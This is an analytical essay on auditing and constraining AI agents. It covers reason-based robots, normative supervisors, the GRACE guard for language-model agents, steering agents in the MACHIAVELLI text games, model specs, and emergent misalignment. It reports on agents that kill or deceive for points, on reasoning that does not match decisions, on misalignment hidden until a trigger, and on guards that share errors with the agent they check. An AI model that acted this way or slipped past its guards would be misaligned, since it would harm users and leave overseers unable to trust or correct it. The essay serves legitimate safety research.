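A verdict of no violation is harder to interpret because the program returns the same 0 whether the norm didn't apply, the taxi obeyed it, an exception succeeded, or the arguments ended in a tie that the ranking of stakeholders couldn't break. The avatars also judge only what happened. They can't argue that harm was unlikely, so the debate can't show whether the taxi took a reasonable risk.

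Policy orchestration records only which policy was in control at each step, and Neufeld and colleagues object that this doesn't justify the agent's choices. Such a record is still useful alongside the reasons, because control in the reason-based agent passes back and forth between the task policy and the rescue network, and an engineer has to know which one to inspect.

### Why was the move permitted, and why was it chosen?

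Suppose the robot is directly above a person on the bridge and nobody is in the water. The shield blocks "down" and permits the other five moves, and the robot goes left. The moral record explains why the robot didn't go down but not why it went left, since the record would be the same if it had gone right. That choice depends on the task policy's Q-values, which an engineer can print out but a neural network produces.

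Permission can have two explanations in the supervisor's logic. A move is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule makes an explicit exception for it. Pac-Man has weak permission to walk into an empty square, and strong permission to eat a second ghost under the variant that lifts the ban after a first violation. The difference matters to anyone with a complaint, because strong permission means somebody decided to allow the move, not just that nobody thought to forbid it.

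Even with a moral goal, the duty doesn't fully determine the move. Only one move counts as rescuing, but the rescue network determines which one. If a pedestrian asks why the robot had to go through them to reach the swimmer, the record will show that rescuing came first, but not why that route was necessary.

If the robot has no ranking between two conflicting duties, it picks one at random. The record can then show that either duty was acceptable, but the only explanation for the robot's choice is chance.

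### An audit of three decisions

Suppose a city logs every step of its delivery robot's trips and receives three complaints. In the first, the robot pushed a pedestrian off the bridge on its way to a rescue. In the second, a package arrived late because the robot took the far bridge. In the third, the robot pushed someone who had recently moved from the left bridge to the right one, and nobody had retrained the bridge-guarding network. The table shows the log for the decisive step of each trip.

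| | Push during a rescue | Detour | Push with an outdated guarding network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | *B* and *D* | *B* | *B* |
| Binding duty | Rescue people | Don't push anyone | Don't push anyone |
| Conflict between duties | Yes | No | No |
| Moves blocked | None, because the shield is off | None | None |
| In control | Rescue network | Task policy | Task policy |

The first log is a fairly good answer to the complaint. The two duties clashed, and the robot had learned to put rescue first. An engineer can confirm that the ranking mattered by deleting it and rerunning the step many times. Without the ranking, the robot would choose between the duties at random, so it should push the pedestrian in about half of the reruns instead of all of them.

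Finding out where the ranking came from takes more work. The algorithm Dargasz uses keeps the order of the rules but not the corrections that produced it, so a city that wants to know who taught the robot to put rescue first, and after what incident, has to log the corrections too.

The second and third logs are identical, although one describes a harmless detour and the other a collision.

In the second case, the robot learned its route with the shield on. It made its decisive move at the fork, where every move was safe, well before the blocked bridge. The task policy proposed going right, and the shield had nothing to block. The log lists the bridge rule as binding at every step while anyone is on a bridge, including many steps where the rule makes no difference. An auditor who looked for blocked moves would conclude that the delivery task alone explained the route.

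In the third case, the guarding network rated the step onto the right bridge as safe, so the log lists the duty not to push anyone as fulfilled at the moment the robot pushed somebody. This happened 438 times in the experiment with the switched obstacle. The module recorded no conflicts in that experiment, but it also recorded none after retraining, when the robot pushed nobody, so the lack of conflicts isn't a warning sign.

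Dargasz argues that a robot's actions are morally justifiable if its reasoning is sound and its behaviour always follows that reasoning, and that the design ensures the second condition. The 438 pushes are a counterexample, because the robot had accepted the right rule but the network that turned the rule into moves was out of date.

To catch this fault, the city needs a record of outcomes that doesn't come from the moral module. In the simulation, the environment records every push. On a real bridge, a camera or bump sensor could do the same. The city can then look for pushes without a conflict, which are the sign of a faulty guarding network. In three of Dargasz's tests with an up-to-date network, the totals for pushes and conflicts matched, at 44, 40 and 17.

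### Comparing choices with and without the constraint

To explain the detour, an engineer has to find out what the robot would have done if it had never learned under the constraint. This requires a second task policy, trained on the same map without the shield. Switching off the shield isn't enough, because the original policy would still send the robot to the far bridge.

In the earlier fork example, a policy trained without the shield goes left, while one with the correct values for the shielded problem goes right. The constraint therefore caused the detour, which made the trip four steps longer.

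For the third complaint, the engineer needs only a quick test, which is to put the robot back in front of the pedestrian with the shield switched off. The robot makes the same move as before, so the shield had no effect in a state where it should have blocked that move. Comparing two trained policies would show that a robot starting in the top left corner normally takes the left bridge, and that this one went right, towards the person it pushed, because an earlier shield had blocked the left bridge during training.

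A second policy doesn't need much training in the bridge world. The task policy in the main experiment took 3,000 episodes to train, so a copy without the shield would take about 3,000 more. The engineer may not need to train a new one if the robot first learned a rough task policy to give the judge some moves to correct. A saved copy of that policy can serve as the comparison, as long as it trained for long enough on the same map.

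Other difficulties are harder to avoid. Two neural networks can differ just because they started from different random numbers, so a careful engineer would train several policies with the shield and several without. Five of each would take 30,000 episodes, as many as Dargasz used for the single-policy agent. The policies without a shield also have to train in a simulation, because on a real bridge they would push people into the water while they learned.

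To test ten constraints by removing one at a time, an engineer needs ten extra policies, and even those can miss the explanation. Suppose the left bridge is closed for repairs and also has a person standing on it. If the engineer removes the rule against pushing, the robot still takes the right bridge because of the closure. If the engineer removes the closure rule instead, it still does so because of the person. Neither rule seems to matter until the engineer removes both. Checking every combination of ten constraints would take 1,024 policies.

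Agents with separate values for reward and violations, such as π-NoCCHIO, seem to allow an easier comparison. An engineer can look up the move with the highest reward value and see whether the agent gave it up to avoid a violation. For a detour, whether this works depends on how the reward values are calculated. If they are calculated for an agent that will go on obeying the norm, the left route is worth only 0.387 at the fork, because the agent would have to turn back. The right route, worth 0.478, then has the higher reward value, and the norm's influence is hidden again. If they are calculated for an agent that will always take the highest-scoring move, whatever the norms, the left route is worth 0.729 and the comparison works.

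### Whose mistake was it?

Once engineers know which part of the robot produced a bad move, they can repair that part. Deciding who is responsible takes another step, because different people are responsible for different parts.

If the robot follows a ranking exactly as taught, a complaint about the ranking should go to the moral judge, or to whoever appointed the judge. Dargasz doesn't think just anyone should have this authority, and worries about relying on public opinion, since a robot's morals would then rest only on popular approval. One suggestion is to involve ethicists. Another is to start the robot with a few rules that many moral theories support and let the judge refine them.

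The reason theory can also contain rankings that no judge gave, because after each correction the algorithm adds any rankings that follow from the existing order. Suppose a judge ranks rescuing people above not pushing them, and later ranks not pushing people above keeping off the cycle path. The robot will then also rank rescuing people above keeping off the cycle path. The judge might have wanted this ranking too. If it is wrong, the fault lies in the method the robot uses to learn from corrections, and the people who designed that method are better placed than the judge to fix it.

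Errors in translating a duty into moves can be harder to classify. In one game of Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues found that Pac-Man had eaten a forbidden ghost without breaking any rule, because the ghost became scared just as the two collided on a power pellet. The researchers compare this to someone who commits to an action they believe is right before the circumstances change. A stricter designer could add a rule to keep Pac-Man off power pellets when a ghost is close, which would make the same move a violation. So whether anybody made a mistake depends on how cautious the designers meant Pac-Man to be.

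The task policy can be at fault even when the supervisor's report describes every violation as unavoidable. Neufeld and colleagues prove that Pac-Man can be forced to break the rule against eating ghosts in only two kinds of situation. Either it has two ways out and a scared ghost threatens each, or it is in a dead end with a ghost at the only exit. The report's description is correct in both cases, but it covers a single moment, and a policy designed to score points might keep leading Pac-Man into these situations.

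This is how Neufeld and colleagues explain the 55 violations in the variant that let Pac-Man eat more ghosts after the first. The explanation is plausible, but Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in the same number of games under the ordinary rule, and a difference of 12 could be due to chance. Settling the question would take many more games with both versions, since the record of a single violation can't show whether the explanation is right.

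In other cases, more than one part is out of date. When the obstacle moved to the right bridge, the robot needed a new guarding network to stop the pushes and then a new task policy to complete its deliveries. A new task policy alone would probably not have helped, because the old guarding network still treated the left bridge as dangerous. Each part had worked on the map it was trained on. The person most clearly responsible is whoever kept the robot running on a changed map without repeating the tests, and that person doesn't appear in the robot's record.

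### Do stated reasons reflect the real decision?

The reasons in a modular agent's record are at least the ones the program used. The reasoning unit has to derive the duty to rescue before the rescue network can take over, so the duty can't be a justification added afterwards. A language model's explanation has no such guarantee, because the model generates its reasons in the same way as any other text.

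*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the moral reasons that language models give match their choices. The researchers gave six dilemmas to 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife. They asked for each answer in three ways: directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and in the role of a moral philosopher. This produced more than 600 responses.

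Other language models then scored the responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. Its six stages run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules at stage 4, to following universal principles at stage 6. The scorers put 86% of the responses at stage 5 or 6. For comparison, Kasat and colleagues use figures in which about 20% of people reason at those two stages and about half at stage 4.

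The models' reasons and choices mostly matched. Kasat and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and found a value of 0.61. But some models regularly gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning. The researchers call this "moral decoupling" and suspect that training teaches models to sound morally mature without linking that language to their decisions.

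The mismatch is suggestive, but this way of measuring it has a problem. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not to their choices. Two people can both reason at stage 5 and disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug, so it isn't clear what makes a choice a stage 4 choice. The researchers also didn't check the scores against human ratings.

They also found that each model stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas, and concluded that the models weren't responding to the particular problem. That conclusion is too strong, because two answers at the same stage can give quite different reasons.

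A match between a model's stated reasons and its choices doesn't show that the reasons produced the choices. The model could pick an answer in some other way and then write a justification that fits it. Kasat and colleagues accept that settling this would require looking inside the models. They also cite 2025 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who found that even models trained to reason step by step, such as DeepSeek R1, often wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers.

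In *The Hard Part Is ∆*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) propose three safeguards against justifications made up after the decision. The safeguards are for systems that must trade one value against another, such as honesty against kindness when giving a patient bad news. The system should choose its rule and its response before it writes the final text. It should record the decision in fixed fields, such as the rule applied and the value sacrificed, rather than in free prose. Engineers should rerun the case with small changes to see whether the system still selects the same rule.

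These safeguards would make explanations easier to check, but they don't quite establish that the stated rule made the difference. A system could pass the stability test by naming the same rule every time. Engineers should also delete the rule, or make another change that ought to alter the decision, and see whether the behaviour changes. Deleting a rule is easy in the reason-based agent, where each rule is a line in a graph. Hughes and Nguyen also describe a small benchmark for their design, but it tests whether a system follows the procedure, not whether its moral choices are good.

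Even a faithful explanation is only useful if people can understand it. Neither Dargasz nor Neufeld and colleagues tested their records on users, so their experiments don't show whether people can. Dargasz suggests a version of the Ethical Turing Test in which people see the robot's reasoning as well as its behaviour, and judge whether its decisions are morally adequate. A harder test would be to give people the matching logs of the detour and the collision and see whether they noticed that something was missing.

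## Can the division be imposed on agents built on language models?

The delivery robot and Pac-Man choose from a handful of moves, so a moral module can check every one. An agent built on a language model can write any sentence or use any program it has access to, and its developers usually train its skills and values into the same network. Jahn and colleagues designed GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment) to impose the division on such an agent from outside. GRACE places an existing agent between a moral module and a guard without changing the agent's network.

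### One function becomes three

An ordinary agent updates its memory, *b*, with the latest observation, *o*, and its policy, π, then picks an action, *a*:

*b*ₜ = *u*(*b*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), *a*ₜ = π(*b*ₜ)

For a language model, the memory is the conversation so far. GRACE replaces the single policy with three functions:

1. Φ = MM(*o*ₜ). The moral module (MM) reads the observation and returns Φ, a set of permitted types of action.
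2. *a′* = DMM(Φ, *o*ₜ). The decision-making module (DMM), which contains the original agent and is the task part of the design, receives that set and proposes an action, *a′*.
3. *a*ₜ = Guard(*a′*, Φ, *o*ₜ). The guard lets the proposal through if it fits a permitted type and otherwise rejects it.

Unlike the delivery robot's task policy, the task part in GRACE receives the moral verdict as an input. If that part is a language model, a developer could put the verdict in its prompt in plain words, and the model might change its plan without retraining, which the robot at the blocked bridge couldn't do. The moral module can also send the reasons for its verdict. Without them, the agent would have to find out by trial and error why some actions are forbidden, which Jahn and colleagues call Kafkaesque.

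### Why the norms refer to types of action

The gap between a duty and a basic action is especially wide for a language model, because countless different strings of words could fulfil the same duty. GRACE therefore describes behaviour at three levels:

- A primitive action is something the agent does directly, such as dialling a number or generating the next few words.
- A macro action is a sequence of primitive actions together with their effects, such as a whole emergency call.
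- A macro action type is a condition that a macro action either meets or fails to meet, such as "report a risk of harm".

The norms apply to types of action, so the guard has to check whether a primitive action *a* in state *s* accords with a permitted type φ. Jahn and colleagues write this as *a* ⊨ₛ φ.

The division is sometimes easy to impose. If a therapy assistant tries to report a risk of self-harm by phone, the guard can reject the call when the number isn't an emergency number. It is harder to check what the assistant says on the call, but the guard has to do this too, because naming the wrong park would send help to the wrong place. Privacy is harder still, because what a sentence reveals depends on who hears it. A spouse could work out a patient's location from "They're where they always walk the dog", but a stranger couldn't.

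Jahn and colleagues suggest writing the types in a temporal logic and deriving the guard from the formulas. A formula can require that the assistant never discloses a location, but some component still has to recognise a disclosure. For free text, that component will probably be another language model.

### The patient in the park

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with two rules like the delivery robot's, except that each contains a variable, *X*, which the module fills in from the conversation:

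- If *X* is privacy-sensitive data, protect *X*.
- If the patient expresses an explicit wish *X*, follow it.

The rule about wishes has priority. A depressed patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The patient's location is sensitive and the message contains no explicit wish, so the only permitted type is "protect the location". The assistant can't alert the emergency services effectively without saying where the patient is, so it does nothing. The guard approves because the assistant hasn't disclosed any information.

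The moral advisor, GRACE's counterpart to the moral judge, objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because it was foreseeable. The module has no rule for reporting foreseeable risks of harm, so it adds one and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only rule that had applied in the case.

Later a patient sends the same message with a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply, and reporting conflicts with both privacy and the patient's wish. Reporting outranks privacy, but the module has no ranking between reporting and the wish, because the advisor's correction only ranked reporting against privacy. The module therefore permits either following the wish or reporting the risk.

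Dargasz's robot would pick one at random. GRACE leaves the choice to the task part, which can consider its therapeutic aims, how likely the patient is to go through with the plan, and whether an intervention would work. In the example, the task part decides to make the call because that best fits its goal of providing appropriate therapy.

Whether to override the wishes of someone who plans to hurt themselves is a moral decision, probably the hardest in the example, but the part that makes it was supposed to handle only the task. The outcome then depends on how a developer trained that part. An assistant trained to earn high ratings from patients might learn that they dislike being reported, and leave this patient alone in the park. The guard would approve that too. The module gains a ranking only if the advisor objects afterwards. If the advisor accepts the choice, the module records nothing,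 and the assistant may choose differently next time.

Leaving the choice to the task part is still better than choosing at random, because the task part can estimate the likelihood of harm, which matters morally. A designer could instead send unresolved conflicts to a person on duty, if the patient can wait.

The set of permitted types has another weakness. As Jahn and colleagues describe the guard, an action passes if it fits at least one permitted type. Suppose a patient mentions their address and asks not to talk about their family. The duties to protect the address and to follow the patient's wish both apply and don't conflict, so the module returns both types. A reply that avoids the family but reveals the address would pass, because it fits the second type.

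In the park, the set no longer contains the privacy duty, because the reporting rule outranks it. An assistant that decides not to report could therefore give the patient's location to an advertiser without breaking any duty in the set. The module could avoid both problems by returning whole combinations, such as "follow the wish and protect the location" or "report the risk". The logic would also have to change, because a higher-ranked rule that applies defeats a lower one even when the agent doesn't follow the higher one.

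These imagined conversations illustrate the design but don't test it. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, *rbama* for reinforcement learning and *guardiance* for language models, but report no measurements from either. In the version of their paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still leave the evaluation for later. Their plan includes measuring the extra computing time and how reliably agents keep to the norms, and studying whether real people can advise the system.

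### Steering a trained agent in text games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of steering an already trained agent from outside. It uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenarios. In each scenario, the player reads a passage and picks from a list of actions. The benchmark labels each action with the points it earns and any wrongs it involves, such as killing or deception. The main agents tested learn Q-values, like the delivery robot, and use a language model only to turn the text into numbers.

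The researchers trained these agents purely to score points in ten of the games. They also trained a separate classifier for each kind of wrongdoing, using other games from the benchmark. When an agent plays, the program mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(*a*) = (1 − α)*P*ₜₐₛₖ(*a*) + α*P*ₘₒᵣₐₗ(*a*)

*P*ₜₐₛₖ gives higher probability to actions with high Q-values, and *P*ₘₒᵣₐₗ gives higher probability to actions that the classifier rates as unlikely to involve the wrong in question. At α = 0 the agent pursues only points, and at α = 1 only the classifier affects its choices. In one scene the player stands over a wounded man. The original agent snaps his neck to save resources, while the steered agent takes his water and other supplies but leaves him alive.

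| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Same agent, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Same agent, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 |
| Guided by the benchmark's correct labels | 13.1 | 82 |

The points-only agent commits far more violations than random play, so these games often reward bad behaviour. Steering with α = 0.5 removes the excess but lowers the agent's score by nearly half. At α = 1, the agent scores no better than random play.

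Mujtaba and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour. Some of it surely is necessary, but the agent with the artificial conscience, from earlier work on the benchmark, casts doubt on the rest. During that agent's training, a similar classifier lowered the Q-values of actions it rated as harmful. The agent cut violations almost as much as steering with α = 0.5 did, and lost only about 7% of the points. As at the blocked bridge, an agent that learns with the moral check in place can find other ways to do well.

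The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, because each steered agent targeted only one kind of harm, while the conscience covered several at once. The totals in the table are averages over these steered agents. Strong steering did better than the conscience on the harm it targeted. Killing fell from 162 to 50 with α = 1, compared with 102 for the agent with the conscience.

The mixing formula probably explains part of the lost score. Suppose a scenario offers three harmless actions, and the task policy gives the most profitable one a probability of 0.8. The classifier rates all three alike, so it gives each about a third. With α = 0.5, the probability of the most profitable action drops to 0.57. Now suppose a second scenario offers two actions, and one is a killing. If the task policy gives the killing 0.9 and the classifier gives it 0.05, the mixture gives it 0.475. If the agent samples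 its actions from these probabilities, it loses points in the harmless scenario and still kills almost half the time in the second. A filter like Pac-Man's normative supervisor would leave the probabilities in the harmless scenario unchanged and remove the killing, as long as it recognised it.

Better classifiers would help only up to a point. Even an agent guided by the correct labels killed about 30% as often as one that acted at random, presumably because some scenarios offer no way to avoid killing.

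Steering against one wrong can also encourage another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to increase when deception and spying decreased, and vice versa, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. A module with a norm against killing but none against lying could make an agent more dishonest.

Run-time steering saves work because a designer can change α or the target without retraining the agent, which took several hours for each game. Someone with bad intentions can do the same, so an outside module is only as trustworthy as the people who can change it. When the researchers reversed the steering on the agents with a conscience, deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the level of the agents trained only on points.

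In another test, Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, chose actions from a prompt. Adding an ethical statement to the prompt lowered its violations from 104 to 97. The model played barely better than chance with or without the statement, so the result is weak evidence of whether today's much stronger models would follow a list of permitted actions.

### Training the values into the model

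AI companies usually write down how a model should behave and then train it to do so. OpenAI's document is its Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets firm boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A "chain of command" settles conflicts between their instructions. It resembles the priority order in a reason theory, but it mainly ranks the sources of instructions, not moral reasons.

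OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now take more consequential actions and need to do more than interpret specific instructions. They have to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining under human oversight.

The case of the patient in the park illustrates OpenAI's point. The moral module had a rule about privacy but none about self-harm, so it stopped the assistant from getting help. A model that understood why people value privacy would probably have called for help. The advisor's correction helps only later patients.

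Jones and colleagues propose that an agent should recognise when a conflict is new before acting on its existing policy, and then look for further relevant information. GRACE has no such step, so its module treats an emergency that no rule covers like any other message. Jahn and colleagues would, at least in principle, let the wrapped agent challenge the rules, though the advisor would have the final say. Such a challenge might have saved the patient, but only if the task part had good moral judgment of its own.

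Judgment inside a network is hard to inspect. Jahn and colleagues raise this objection to Constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic researchers in which a model learns from written principles. Although the principles are public, the reasoning that applies them is hidden.

A written specification gives some separation. Anyone can read the Model Spec, and OpenAI can revise it without redesigning the tasks its models perform. But the models then have to learn the revision. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a Reuters report in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), wrote that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and that the company is exploring training methods to help them absorb it. In GRACE, by contrast, a new rule would take effect with the next message.

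Training also needs examples that show what the principles mean in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. A moral advisor's corrections should be more useful, because each one comes from a case the agent got wrong.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

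If one network holds both skills and values, training it for a task might change its values too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that this can happen. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared in a control that presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. The code alone therefore can't explain the change. The misbehaviour seems to depend on what the examples imply about the person or program writing them, since it is wrong to slip security holes into somebody's software but not to show them to students.

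The 2026 experiments looked for the cause inside the network. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. The researchers found a small set of directions in that space, a "persona subspace", that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. These directions were already there before any fine-tuning. For a single direction *u* of length 1, removing it from an activation *x* means replacing *x* with

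*x* − (*x* · *u*)*u*

which leaves everything else about *x* unchanged. When the researchers removed the whole subspace throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had had no fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. Removing it from the gradient, the correction that training makes to the network's weights, had almost no effect and left the rate at 26.6%.

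Removing and adding the same directions changes the behaviour in opposite ways, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation that the directions cause the behaviour. It also suggests that developers could get something like separate training within a single network by holding the persona fixed while the model learns its task. They would have to check that the model still learned the task equally well.

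Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions much worse than others. In one fine-tuning set-up, they varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow lesson equally well but behave better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could also use the model's activations from before the narrow training to predict which questions it would answer badly.

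The explanation isn't settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three rival accounts, which attribute the problem to a hidden persona, the intent that the data implies, or the training process. Most remedies reduce the problem without removing it. Some only hide it, and the model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a particular context triggers it. A misalignment rate of 0.0% on one set of questions doesn't rule that out. The measurements are also unreliable, since different judges can give the same answers quite different scores, and the usual measure doesn't distinguish a misaligned model from one that has become less capable.

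Emergent misalignment gives developers a good reason to recheck a model's moral behaviour after training it for a new job, even a narrow one. It doesn't show that all task training damages a model's values, because the security-course version did little harm. The effect may even help developers who want to train values in, because good lessons might spread far beyond their subject, as bad ones can. A model could then act decently in situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

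### Would an outside module be immune?

The rules in GRACE's moral module are a list outside the task network, so fine-tuning that network on insecure code could not delete the duty to report a risk of harm. This advantage follows from the design rather than from an experiment. The studies of emergent misalignment examined what happens inside models, and Jahn and colleagues haven't tried GRACE on a model that has become misaligned.

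A misaligned task part could still do damage wherever the module leaves it a choice. In the park example, it could choose, for bad reasons, to respect the patient's wish. It could also call the emergency services, as the module permits, but describe the patient so vaguely that nobody finds them.

The module also has to establish the facts before it can apply its rules. "I will hurt myself" is explicit, but a patient might instead write, "You won't have to worry about me after tonight." Logic alone can't determine whether that message makes harm foreseeable. A language model probably has to make that judgment, and if it misses the meaning, the module won't apply the rule, even if its reasoning is valid.

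The risk is greater if the same kind of model does the task and the checking. Suppose an assistant proposes a harmful action in 20 of every 1,000 conversations, and a guard misses one in ten of them. That is roughly how often Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers missed the wrongs they were looking for. If the guard's errors are independent of the assistant's, two harmful actions get through. But if developers built both from one base model, the wording that misleads the assistant may also mislead the guard. A guard that missed 60% of the assistant's mistakes would let 12 through, even if it missed only one in ten harmful actions on a general test.

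Zhang and colleagues' results make it more plausible that the assistant and the guard will share errors. If a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict where it will go wrong afterwards, two models fine-tuned from the same base model may well go wrong in the same places. Using a different base model for the guard should help, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text and could still share some blind spots. Developers can measure the overlap by testing the guard on harmful actions that the assistant has proposed, and they would need to repeat the test whenever they retrain either model.
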